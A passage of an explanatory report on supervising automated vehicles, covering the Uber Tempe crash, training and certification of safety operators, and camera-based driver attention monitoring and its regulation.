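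Uber replaced the laptop with a dashboard tablet, on which the lone operator recorded events with one or two touches. Operators now sometimes had to look away from the road as part of the job. Vasquez last used the tablet about 19 minutes before the crash, so it did not distract her then, but it made glancing towards the centre of the car look like normal work.

Each car also had a camera pointing at the operator. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever looked at Vasquez's. The Tempe site had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators per supervisor. Watching ten minutes of video of each operator would have taken a supervisor less than three hours a week. If Vasquez behaved on other shifts as she did on this one, ten minutes would probably have been enough to catch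 her.

Uber banned operators from using phones at the wheel and classed this as an offence that put people at risk, for which the penalty was dismissal. Trainers covered the ban in the first week, but operators did not sign it as a separate policy. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found through video checks that 18 operators had broken the ban. It dismissed nine and, despite its own rule, retrained the other nine. A rate of phone use cannot be calculated from these cases because it is unclear how many operators worked in those months or how many of them were checked. Uber made so few checks that more operators probably broke the ban.

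On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed executives and lawyers about the programme's safety problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). In a passage quoted by Gizmodo Australia, Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, that repeated poor driving rarely led to dismissal, and that several drivers did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that he proposed putting a second person back in each car.

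The damage claim is hard to reconcile with Uber's records, which list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode over 18 months, unless Miller was also counting manual driving and minor scrapes. According to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018), the news site The Information, which published the email, checked the email's claims with current and former employees.

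Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. Each decision had a reason: the radars interfered with each other, the tablet made note-taking easier, and more cars meant more testing. But nobody was responsible for assessing the decisions' combined effect, which was to leave one operator, whom nobody was checking, as the only safeguard.

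### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. At that speed an emergency stop takes about 7 metres, a third of the distance needed in Tempe. The NTSB recorded that Uber had changed almost every part of its testing arrangement.

| | At the time of the crash | When testing resumed, December 2018 |
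|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two; the passenger records events and also watches the road |
| Volvo's automatic braking | Off in automated mode | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | One-second delay; no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | No delay; brakes hard even if only to soften a crash |
| Check on attention | Video, seldom reviewed | Camera sounds a chime after several seconds of looking away and alerts a supervisor |
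| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours; compulsory break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift; compulsory break after 2 |
| Phone ban | Part of a policy booklet | Separate policy that each operator signs |
| Safety management | Added to the head of operations' job | Independent department with experienced staff |

Uber also rewrote the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed and to account for jaywalkers. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. To make Volvo's braking work alongside Uber's system, engineers had to change the frequency of Uber's radars and settle which system's commands took priority. They did this within nine months, which suggests the safeguard had been feasible before the crash.

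It is harder to judge how well the new supervision worked, because Uber made all the changes together, tested them on a short, slow route, and sold the division to Aurora Innovation in December 2020. The board said only that the second operator and the live monitoring began to address the problem.

Arizona had required almost nothing of developers that kept a person in the car. The NTSB recommended that the state require developers to apply for permission to test, that each application include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and that experts review it. The NTSB also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, to require the safety reports that developers had been submitting voluntarily, and to evaluate them. Arizona had not changed its rules when the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019.

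Pennsylvania, where Uber resumed testing, issued guidance in July 2018 that officials said was significantly influenced by the crash. For testing at speeds above 25 miles an hour, it asked for either a second operator or enhanced training for a lone operator. The guidance was voluntary, but by late 2019 every developer testing in the state had two people in its cars.

### The operator, the company and the law

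The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, which avoided a possible court precedent on who is liable when an automated car kills someone, according to Fortune (2018). Yavapai County prosecutors took over the criminal case because of a potential conflict of interest in Maricopa County, where Tempe is. In March 2019 they found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, KQED reported. Maricopa County prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded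 not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported.

Because of the plea, no trial settled what she had been looking at. Her lawyers said the television show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read Uber staff messages on a work phone on her knee. In 2018 she had told investigators that the work phone was on the passenger seat and that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradict the second claim. The phone was outside the cabin camera's view. If the lawyers were right, she looked away from the road to read work messages, and a ban on personal phones would not have helped.

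The defence also blamed Uber for sending her out alone, which it argued made a crash only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Streetsblog USA's *Uber Got Off the Hook for Killing a Pedestrian* (2019) objected that sparing Uber signalled to technology companies that they could take extreme risks without punishment. That objection is somewhat overstated, since Uber paid a settlement, lost permission to test in Arizona and closed its Tempe operation. But the operator received the only criminal penalty, although she had the least control over how the tests ran.

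Visual Expert, a site that analyses accidents, makes the more technical objection that the board described at length how badly people supervise automation, then blamed Vasquez for supervising it badly. This gives reason to doubt that an attentive operator would have responded as quickly as an ordinary driver, but it is a weaker defence of Vasquez. The research explains why attention drifts from the road and why people who are watching respond late, but she looked away for a third of the drive, against a rule she knew.

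Dismissing the operator a month earlier would not necessarily have made the programme safe, although her misconduct explains why nobody braked for Herzberg that night. Uber had already caught 18 other operators using phones, even though it rarely checked. Her replacement would also have worked alone, in a car with its automatic braking switched off and a camera that nobody watched.

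## How supervisors are selected and trained

The operator in the Tempe crash had at least three weeks of training and had passed a written test and a driving test. Any claim that training explains a good record among professional operators therefore needs to specify the kind of training. In November 2019, the month the NTSB adopted its report on the crash, AVSC published a best practice for selecting, training and overseeing safety operators. SAE International incorporated it into J3018, its guidance for road tests, in December 2020, and that edition was still current in August 2026. Both documents are voluntary.

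### Choosing operators

Under the consortium's best practice, candidates need three years' experience and three years without a serious driving offence such as street racing, drink-driving or a hit-and-run. They take a basic driving assessment and a test for five types of drug. The employer also checks for criminal offences over at least the same period and rejects anyone with a recent felony.

Employers also use interviews and questionnaires to judge attitude. AVSC wants people who are interested in new technology but "not naively confident" that it will work, and who will keep expecting failures after many trips without one. This is sensible to look for, but a candidate's attitude may change after they have spent time in the car. The screening should keep out bad drivers, but it may do little to find people who are good at watching, because AVSC's best practice includes no test of how well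 someone detects rare events over a long watch. Greenlee's 40-minute simulator drive suggests that an employer could set up such a test.

California has made part of this compulsory. Under rules its DMV adopted in April 2026, test drivers must have held a licence for three years, have no more than one violation point, and not have been at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone. A conviction for driving under the influence disqualifies them for ten years. Developers must enrol their operators in a state scheme that tracks driving records, and immediately remove anyone who stops qualifying. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) shows that these conditions are close to those in force since 2018. It also records that the state once suspended the permit of Pony.ai, a developer now operating in China,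 over safety violations involving its test drivers.

### From the classroom to public roads

Training begins with the automation switched off. In the classroom and on a closed course, trainees learn traffic law, stopping distances, evasive manoeuvres and how to notice when their attention is slipping. They then drive manually, under supervision, in the kind of area where the tests will take place. They must pass a written exam and a practical one before they move on to the automated driving system.

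Operators study what each type of sensor does well and badly, how to tell whether the system is on, and which situations it handles poorly. This is meant to help them adjust their trust in the system as conditions change. For example, an operator who knows that a sensor works poorly in heavy rain can get ready to take over when the rain starts.

Back on the closed course, trainees watch the car handle staged scenes. Actors play the other road users, and the trainers know what the car will do. The trainers then introduce faults, or situations the system cannot handle, and the trainee has to take over. Employers can use a simulator for anything too dangerous to stage. After a second round of written and practical tests, trainees go out on public roads, perhaps at first as passengers or as the second member of a crew. Experienced staff check their work in increasingly difficult traffic. SAE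 International also wants novices to work alongside experienced testers.

Practice with faults has the clearest rationale, because operators rarely have to take over on the road. In the earlier example of a car that fails once every 10,000 miles, a full-time operator meets a failure about every eight weeks. A dozen staged faults in one morning would equal nearly two years' worth on the road. However, trainees know the staged faults are coming. AVSC bars trainers from creating faults on public roads, so operators rehearse takeovers only in places where they expect to need them.

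Training continues after an operator qualifies. Employers periodically re-test operators on their driving and on the current version of the software, and give them refresher courses with more staged faults. Operators who break a rule or spend a long time away may have to retrain. Managers brief crews at least once a day on software changes and known limitations. Nobody tests car owners on the software updates their cars receive.

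The best practice sets no minimum hours, no pass mark and no interval between re-tests, so two companies can follow it and still run very different courses. In 2021 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the four-week course run by one developer, Argo AI, and found that Argo met the industry's standards and in some cases exceeded them, according to AVSC. Such an audit can confirm that a company teaches what it should, but it does not measure how many failures the graduates miss.

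### Testing whether operators can do the job

That gap is the main objection in Koopman's *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024). Koopman recommends J3018 as a minimum but thinks it puts too little emphasis on measuring whether operators reduce the risk. In his view, it seems to treat training as sufficient, and he wants developers to monitor their operators' effectiveness as well.

Measuring how often an operator misses failures would take many staged faults. If an operator handles all n faults in a test, their miss rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that someone misses fewer than one failure in 50 therefore takes about 150 faults without a miss, and showing fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000, which is more than any trainee will sit through. A company with 254 operators, as Uber had in Tempe, could reach 3,000 by giving each operator 12 faults, but it would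 learn only their average miss rate and could still employ a few very poor supervisors. Operators would also miss fewer faults in these tests than on the road, because people on a test track expect something to go wrong.

California leaves most decisions about selecting and training safety operators to the developers. In June 2026, 36 developers held permits for testing with a driver, according to the California State Assembly. Their training programmes must include time at the wheel with an experienced driver, and defensive driving with practice at recovering from hazardous situations. They must also match the operator's experience to the maturity of the software. SAE International has similarly said that early prototypes needing frequent intervention call for different skills from more advanced ones, according to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*.

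The developer sends the California DMV an outline of its training course and certifies that each operator has completed the course. The DMV then issues the operator a permit without examining them. The $50 fee for adding up to 20 operators and ten vehicles to an application would not pay for many examinations. The rules help exclude people with bad driving records, but a permit is weak evidence that its holder can supervise an automated vehicle.

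Operators can now take an examination that is independent of their employer. In July 2026 SAE International issued *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), a procedure under which certified examiners test individual operators. It adds an endorsement to the general driving certificate in SAE International's *Driving Level Skill Certification* (2025), which has similar endorsements for winter driving and towing trailers. The qualification is voluntary, and operators keep it when they change employers. California's rules, which are three months older, do not require it.

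### What a car buyer gets

A car buyer gets a manual, whatever explanation the dealer offers and, in some cars, an on-screen tutorial. Most drivers learn to use partial automation mainly by trial and error, according to *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025), from the AAA Foundation, the American motoring association's research charity. Drivers can learn the controls this way, but it is a poor way to learn about rare failures because the system works nearly every time they use it.

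| Stage | AVSC best practice | California's rules for test drivers | US car owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving record | Three years' experience; no serious offence in that time | Three years with a licence; at most one violation point; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | Driving licence |
| Instruction | Classroom lessons on driving, sensors and known limits | Lessons on the system's capabilities and limits | Manual, dealer's explanation or tutorial, usually optional |
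| Practice with failures | Closed course, sometimes with a simulator | Recovering from hazardous situations | None required |
| Accompanied driving | With experienced staff | With an experienced driver | None required |
| Tests | Written and practical, at two stages | No state examination | None on the system |
| Later checks | Re-tests and refresher courses | Continuous check of driving record | None on the system |

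A 2021 study by DeGuzman and colleagues found persistent misconceptions among owners about the limits of adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, the two functions that partial automation combines. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes a discussion among eleven Dutch driving examiners, who partly blamed such misunderstandings on how these systems reach the market. They said that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure that drivers understand the systems. The group was small, and examiners may be inclined to favour more instruction, but a new owner in the United States does not have to show anyone that they understand the system.

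Owners might well accept more training if they could do it in the car at their own pace, which is what owners in the AAA Foundation's focus groups said they wanted. They rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff. The foundation's researchers then lent people a Ford Mustang Mach-E for a 107-mile drive and left training materials in it without telling them to use any. Half could watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive lessons at set points on the route. More than 80% of those offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and drivers were significantly more likely to use the lessons than the video or a printed flip-book.

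That figure probably overstates how often ordinary buyers would take the training. The drivers knew they were in a study, and the researchers had chosen a quiet route and put the lessons on straight stretches with no merging traffic. A manufacturer would have to find equally safe moments on every road its customers use. The researchers measured only whether people took the training, not whether it made them better supervisors.

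Governments have mostly encouraged driver training rather than required it. Britain's Department for Transport has suggested in-car lessons and demonstrations at the point of sale for automated lane keeping, according to *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). China went further in 2025, when its Ministry of Public Security responded to several fatal crashes by issuing guidelines telling carmakers to run robust training programmes for users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems.

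A mandatory Chinese standard for Level 2 cars takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its safety requirements cover user instructions and user training, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). "User training" could mean anything from a two-minute video to a test that unlocks the system. Only training close to the test would resemble what hired safety operators receive.

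### Knowledge of the system's limits

Training can improve what people know about the system, how well they take over, and how long they stay attentive. Knowledge is the easiest to improve. According to earlier research cited by the AAA Foundation, formal instruction helps drivers understand partial automation. But this understanding matters for safety only if better-informed drivers behave differently.

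Reading the manual does not seem to prepare drivers well for malfunctions. In the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, drivers who had read about the system's limits and how to override it still reacted to malfunctions more slowly than people driving manually. The researchers suggested keeping the system locked until the driver has watched an explanatory video, but had not tested whether a video works better than a manual.

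The emphasis of training may matter more than its format. In *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), DeGuzman and Donmez compared drivers given no training, training about the system's limitations, or training about the driver's own responsibility. Only the responsibility training improved behaviour in the simulator. According to Wang and colleagues, the responsibility group also took over faster than the limitations group. One explanation is that drivers taught a list of limitations can relax whenever none seems to apply, while drivers who feel responsible have to watch all the time.

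Wang and colleagues also report from this research that learning about the system's limitations can make people, especially novices, less interested in using it. They treat this as a drawback, but it may improve safety if driving manually is at least as safe as using the automation, since drivers who leave it off avoid the risk of supervising it badly.

The Volvo track tests are the clearest case in which knowledge did not change what people did. Some drivers had half an hour of training that covered the kind of failure they later faced, and 27% of them crashed, compared with 31% of those who had only a manual and attention warnings. One fewer crash among the 16 people with the manual would have reversed the order. The comparison is rough because the two groups took part in separate experiments, and with so few people, a moderate benefit from training could have gone undetected.

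### Takeover skill

The evidence for practice at taking over is stronger, though most of it applies to cars that prompt the driver to take over. Wang and colleagues divided 48 novice drivers, aged 18 to 30, into three groups of 16. One group learned only the basics of using the system. A second also studied its limitations, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibility, partly through videos and reports of real crashes. The third had all of this plus practice at taking over. All three groups were then tested in a simulated Level 3 car that prompted them to take over while they were busy with something else.

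Both groups with extra training looked back at the road and took over sooner than the group taught only the basics, and the difference was too large to put down to chance. One of these groups had lessons but no practice, so lessons alone can apparently speed up a response. The group that practised also steered more smoothly and made fewer glances of over two seconds away from the road. These two benefits are less certain, because the researchers compared the groups on at least eight measures, and chance alone would produce a difference in glances this large about one time in 25.

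The result is encouraging for Level 3, but it covers only part of a Level 2 owner's job, because the simulated car alerted its drivers when they needed to act and a Level 2 owner may have to notice this without an alert. The participants had held a licence for less than a year and had driven under 5,000 kilometres in the previous year, so they had more to learn than a typical safety operator.

Operators practise with failures that the car does not announce, in the vehicle they will supervise, and repeat the exercise in refresher courses. This practice is the strongest reason to think the professional course is better than any training an owner receives. No experiment described here has compared people trained this way with ordinary owners, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

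### Sustained attention

The evidence for training is weakest on keeping supervisors attentive, which is where they most need help. A driver can know every limitation of a system and still look at a phone. Experience with a system can even make distraction worse. Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found that drivers experienced with partial automation were almost twice as likely to do something distracting with the system on as when driving manually. Drivers new to the technology were less likely to be distracted with it on, although they tended to become drowsy.

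People who choose to use automation for a long time may differ from newcomers in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that experience caused the distraction, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Wang and colleagues found no difference in trust between their three groups, even though the training changed how people behaved. Trust seems to depend more on how the car performs than on what an instructor says about it.

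Training may still affect attention. Drivers who had practised taking over looked away for long periods less often, even in a Level 3 car that permitted it. DeGuzman and Donmez's responsibility training also improved behaviour, though the car was monitoring attention too. But these were simulator sessions with a researcher in charge, so they cannot show what the same people would do after six months of uneventful commuting.

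AVSC recommends testing operators often and at random moments on the closed course to make them more aware of when their minds have drifted. This seems worth trying, but AVSC cites no evidence that the awareness carries over to public roads. It also recommends cameras that watch the operator and a break every two hours.

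## How attention is monitored

The camera that AVSC recommends for test cars is part of the kind of monitoring system that many private cars also use. Sensors measure signals such as where the person is looking, and software infers whether they are paying attention. If they seem inattentive for longer than a set limit, the car warns them, then warns more insistently, and may finally slow down or turn off the automation. Employers can also have staff review the video, respond to alerts from the car and decide whether the operator keeps the job.

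### What the sensors can and cannot detect

The simplest sensor measures torque, the small turning force that a hand exerts on the steering wheel. It can miss a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it, and it can register a nudge from a driver who is reading a phone. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month when Autopilot relied on torque alone. In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. The driver had at least one hand on the wheel in roughly half of these cases, so the sensor was wrong about hands, but the driver may still have been looking elsewhere.

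A camera facing the driver comes closer to measuring attention. Software finds landmarks on the face and uses them to work out which way the head points and, in better systems, where the eyes are looking. The Sydney system that Gerling Konrad and colleagues built used only the sideways angle of the head, so it could have missed an operator looking down at a phone on their knee. It also ignored anything more than 15 metres ahead, a distance the Uber car in Tempe would have covered in less than a second. The system's comparison of head direction with the objects around the car is more promising, because it might show that a supervisor is facing the road but has not looked towards a pedestrian at the kerb.

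Detecting sleepiness takes other measurements, mostly of the eyelids. Tesla's camera counts yawns and blinks, and the software combines them with signs such as drifting in the lane, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cabin Camera gets an incredible new feature for added driver safety*. The software can issue a warning above about 40 miles an hour, after at least ten minutes of manual driving. The warning tells a tired driver to pull over and rest or to turn on Full Self-Driving. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the finding that people who supervise a car get sleepier than people who drive one.

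Software can infer phone use from a downward gaze or from hands that are holding something. Occupied hands seem to be harder to detect. IIHS tested 14 partial automation systems for *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Ford's two systems monitored drivers best, but even they failed to detect that the driver's hands were busy with something else.

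### How long the car waits

Checking a mirror takes a driver's eyes off the road ahead, so a monitoring system has to allow some glances away. A very short time limit on glances would set off alarms during good driving, while a long one would miss real lapses in attention.

Under IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), the protocol behind the ratings, a car must give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging to earn the top grade for attention reminders. Within 20 seconds it must add a third kind or begin an emergency slowdown. For the top grade in emergency procedures, the car must begin the slowdown within 35 seconds, call for help, and lock the driver out of the automation until they restart the car. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 310 metres in 10 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35.

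Those limits suit a driver who is asleep or ill, but they do little about short glances away from the road, which can also be dangerous. The supervisor in the stationary-truck example had roughly 2.5 seconds to react. A driver with the same time to react might repeatedly look at a phone for five seconds and then at the road for one. If each glance at the road resets the timer, a 10-second limit never triggers an alert. But the driver would look up too late to brake for any failure that begins in the first 2.5 seconds of a glance at the phone. That period makes up about 42% of each six-second cycle, so the driver would miss at least that share of such failures without a warning.

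Carmakers can set shorter limits. When IIHS had a driver look away with both hands full, the Teammate system in a Lexus LS gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. One of Nissan's systems took about six seconds to give its first two alerts. Seven of the 14 systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds. IIHS thought a software update alone could fix some of the shortcomings.

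### Ford, GM and Tesla

Only the Lexus system was rated "acceptable" overall in the 2024 tests. Two systems, including GM's Super Cruise, were "marginal", and the other 11 were "poor". The overall ratings are an unreliable measure of how well a car monitors attention, because the heaviest penalties are for letting people use the automation with their seat belt unfastened or automatic emergency braking switched off. The table gives the grades from IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, with penalty points calculated from the protocol's weights. The Tesla entries are for 2023 software.

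| | Ford BlueCruise | GM Super Cruise | Tesla Autopilot | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Acceptable | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Attention reminders | Good | Good | Poor | Acceptable |
| Emergency procedures | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Penalty points for these three | 20 | 30 | 65 | 40 |
| Seat belt and other safety features | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor |
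| Total penalty points | 73 | 46 | 130 | 110 |
| Overall rating | Poor | Marginal | Poor | Poor |

BlueCruise did better than Super Cruise on attention, and as well as the Lexus. Its overall rating was worse because 50 of its 73 points were for safety features. Super Cruise was the only one of the 14 systems with all three emergency procedures, while BlueCruise had one. Ford's better monitoring probably matters more when a driver glances at a phone, and GM's emergency response when a driver has passed out.

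GM's "poor" rating for driver monitoring may mostly reflect how Super Cruise behaves when its view of the driver is blocked. Under the protocol, a system gets no credit for tracking the eyes or head unless it also detects when it can't see the driver. Super Cruise can evidently detect some inattention, since it met every requirement for attention reminders in a test where the driver looked away from the road.

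IIHS ran the tests in daylight and good weather, on straight roads, and counted the worst of three attempts. The grades therefore describe how a car responds to a staged lapse in attention in easy conditions, not how attentive its owners are.

### Tesla's alerts since late 2025

Tesla has changed its monitoring several times since those tests. Drivers in the United States have been able to use Full Self-Driving without touching the wheel since 2024, when Tesla switched to monitoring them with the cabin camera, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. In November 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders the company would effectively allow texting at the wheel within a month or two. In December he said version 14.2.1 allowed it, depending on the surrounding traffic.

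In Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.2.1 texting and driving*, a reporter looked at a phone for about five seconds at a time, for no more than a minute per attempt, in light and then medium traffic, and got no alert. This is weak evidence that the monitoring changed, since a system with IIHS's 10-second limit would not have given an alert either. The reporter recalled getting alerts from earlier versions after looking out of the side window for about as long, but did not test an old version for comparison.

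Better evidence comes from Musk, who said that version 14.3.3, which Tesla released in May 2026, gave considerably fewer warnings, according to Rambler's *Tesla ослабила слежку за водителем*. It seems safe to conclude that Tesla relaxed its alerts in the United States. It is unclear by how much, because none of these reports gives the limit in seconds before and after the change. Texting while driving remains illegal in 49 states whatever the car permits, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has asked Tesla to explain Musk's post about it.

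*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The 43 videos show that people can sleep at the wheel long enough to be filmed, but not how often the monitoring fails, since nobody films the drivers it wakes. SlashGear reported that the car alerts a driver who is dozing off but does not pull over. Digital Trends reported that the driver who hit a patrol car in California in October told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. If he was right, the car either failed to detect that he was asleep or did not stop in time.

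RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's system in April 2026 after more than 18 months of tests. RDW requires sensors to check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. A driver who is persistently inattentive temporarily loses the system. On 16 November RDW approved a stricter version that warns drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 kilometres an hour, according to Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*. UA.News reported that looking away while the car is manoeuvring now counts as a full violation. Playtech pointed out that the same type of camera can work under different rules in Europe and America. Tesla's looser American alerts are therefore a choice rather than a limit of the hardware.

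RDW attributes much of the safety of Tesla's system to strict monitoring. In April it said that the monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance. By June, it had weakened this claim to "at least as safe" in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects that RDW has not published its test criteria or results, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026). In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, ETSC asked how reliably the car detects that a driver is holding something, the test that Ford's systems failed.

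### What drivers learn from alerts

In the month-long Tesla study, IIHS found that the rate of first reminders rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, whereas it should have fallen if the alerts worked as intended. The rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, so the share of reminders that escalated fell by about 71%. A company that looked only at escalated warnings might conclude that its customers had become more attentive.

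As the weeks went on, drivers became quicker at dealing with the alerts. They also increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel in the ten seconds before and after each alert. After an alert stopped, they took their hands off again sooner. IIHS could not say how much this affected safety, because the lapses became more frequent but shorter.

Lockout, the last resort, happened 16 times, 12 of them to one driver. Losing Autopilot for the rest of the trip evidently did not deter that person. A study of only 14 drivers can't show how common such people are, but they are the drivers who most need effective monitoring.

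A second study, by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lent 29 people a Volvo S90 for four weeks. On highways, they ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Volvo's partial automation on than when driving unassisted. Volvo improved the attention reminders partway through the research, but the people who drove after the update were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system. By then, however, the researchers had begun recruiting only frequent highway drivers, and they said they could not link the differences between the groups to the software.

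Both studies used cars from 2020 or earlier, and the Tesla had no camera monitoring. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, argued that drivers will nudge the wheel if they learn that this counts as paying attention. By the same reasoning, drivers monitored by a camera should learn to look at the road, which is closer to what they need to do. But the Volvo track tests showed that a driver can look ahead and still expect the car to brake.

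Carmakers may also be able to keep drivers engaged by letting them steer without switching off the automation. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers whose cars allowed this were more inclined to take an active role. Of the 14 systems, only Super Cruise and both Tesla systems switched off lane centring when the driver steered.

Drivers say they would accept close monitoring. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* reported high acceptance of several kinds, for both hands-on and hands-free systems. That acceptance may fall after a month of warnings every three miles, and Musk evidently expects customers to welcome fewer warnings. Mukherjee and colleagues cite an interview study of 103 Tesla users, which found that some owners deliberately defeat the monitoring.

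### Rules and the 2023 recall

Europe requires approval before a system reaches the road. The main standard is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from UNECE, the United Nations body that sets vehicle rules. It came into force in September 2024 and covers "driver control assistance systems", which help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires these systems to detect a disengaged driver and ask them to put their hands on the wheel.

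In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that would let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026). The package, which was under formal review in April, would also strengthen monitoring of driver disengagement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). *UN R171* also records that Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres initiated by the car would bring assistance too close to full automated driving. The worry is reasonable because people easily stop expecting to act, and the monitoring would have to compensate for giving drivers even less to do.

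Tesla's European approval uses an exemption for new technology that existing rules do not fully cover. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that EU member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on extending it across the Union. If they reject it, the Dutch authority must withdraw its approval within six months. Italy has recognised the approval but still requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, SicurAUTO.it reported.

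Consumer safety ratings also put some pressure on carmakers to monitor drivers' attention. Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-testing programme, revised its protocol for 2026 to give more credit for cameras that track the driver's eyes and head. Carmakers can sell a car that scores badly, but they like to advertise five-star ratings.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator, NHTSA, checks them afterwards, so Tesla can loosen its alerts with a software update without prior approval. NHTSA's strongest remedy is a recall. In December 2023, after an investigation into crashes, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars because Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the fix over the air as update 2023.44.30, according to Teslarati. The update made the warnings more prominent and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

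In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this remedy was adequate, after further crashes in cars that had received it. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. This weakens the safeguard because inattentive drivers can switch it off, an option employers would not give their safety operators.

### How employers watch their operators

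An employer can record its operators and review the video later, or have the car raise an alert during a lapse in attention. Recorded video is good for finding habits. Suppose an operator uses a phone on one shift in ten, and a reviewer watches enough of one randomly chosen shift each week to spot it. The chance of catching the operator is 10% in the first week and rises to about 65% after ten weeks. That would be fast enough to remove a habitual offender from a long test programme, but the operator could hit a pedestrian before being caught. Review also requires somebody to watch the video, and nobody watched Uber's footage of the operator in Tempe.

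Live alerts, like the chime and the message to a supervisor that Uber introduced after the crash, can interrupt a lapse in attention, but they can also be false alarms. One false alarm an hour would be a minor irritation to an operator. A supervisor of 16 operators, the ratio at Uber's Tempe site, would receive one nearly every four minutes. Most of the supervisor's alerts would be false, and checking them is the kind of work that makes people miss rare events. An employer can reduce the number of alerts by notifying the supervisor only of repeated or long lapses and using the chime alone for the rest.

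A second person in the car can see that a colleague is tired, upset or holding a phone below the camera's view, and can speak up at once, without waiting for a set number of seconds to pass. However, two people who share a car all day may become friends, and may then be reluctant to report each other if the friend could lose their job. Video reviewed by someone outside the crew is a useful check on both.

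Limits on hours deal with fatigue, which the other safeguards may detect late or not at all. Gerling Konrad and colleagues designed their system to measure attention to the surroundings, and it does not account for drowsiness. AVSC recommends a break every two hours, and Uber adopted a four-hour limit after the crash. Both apply whether or not a sensor detects a problem. An employer can enforce such limits from its own records, but it still needs someone to check operators' condition at the start of a shift because it cannot make them sleep well the night before.

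Employers can also impose consequences that outlast the drive. The lockout in IIHS's protocol ends when the driver restarts the car, so one Tesla driver could be locked out 12 times in a month. An employer that noticed this pattern could take the operator off the road after the first or second lockout. But it may not act, as Uber's leniency over phone use showed. An operator tempted to pick up a phone has reason to care more about the chance of being caught and dismissed than about the wording of the policy.

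## Pay, pressure and responsibility

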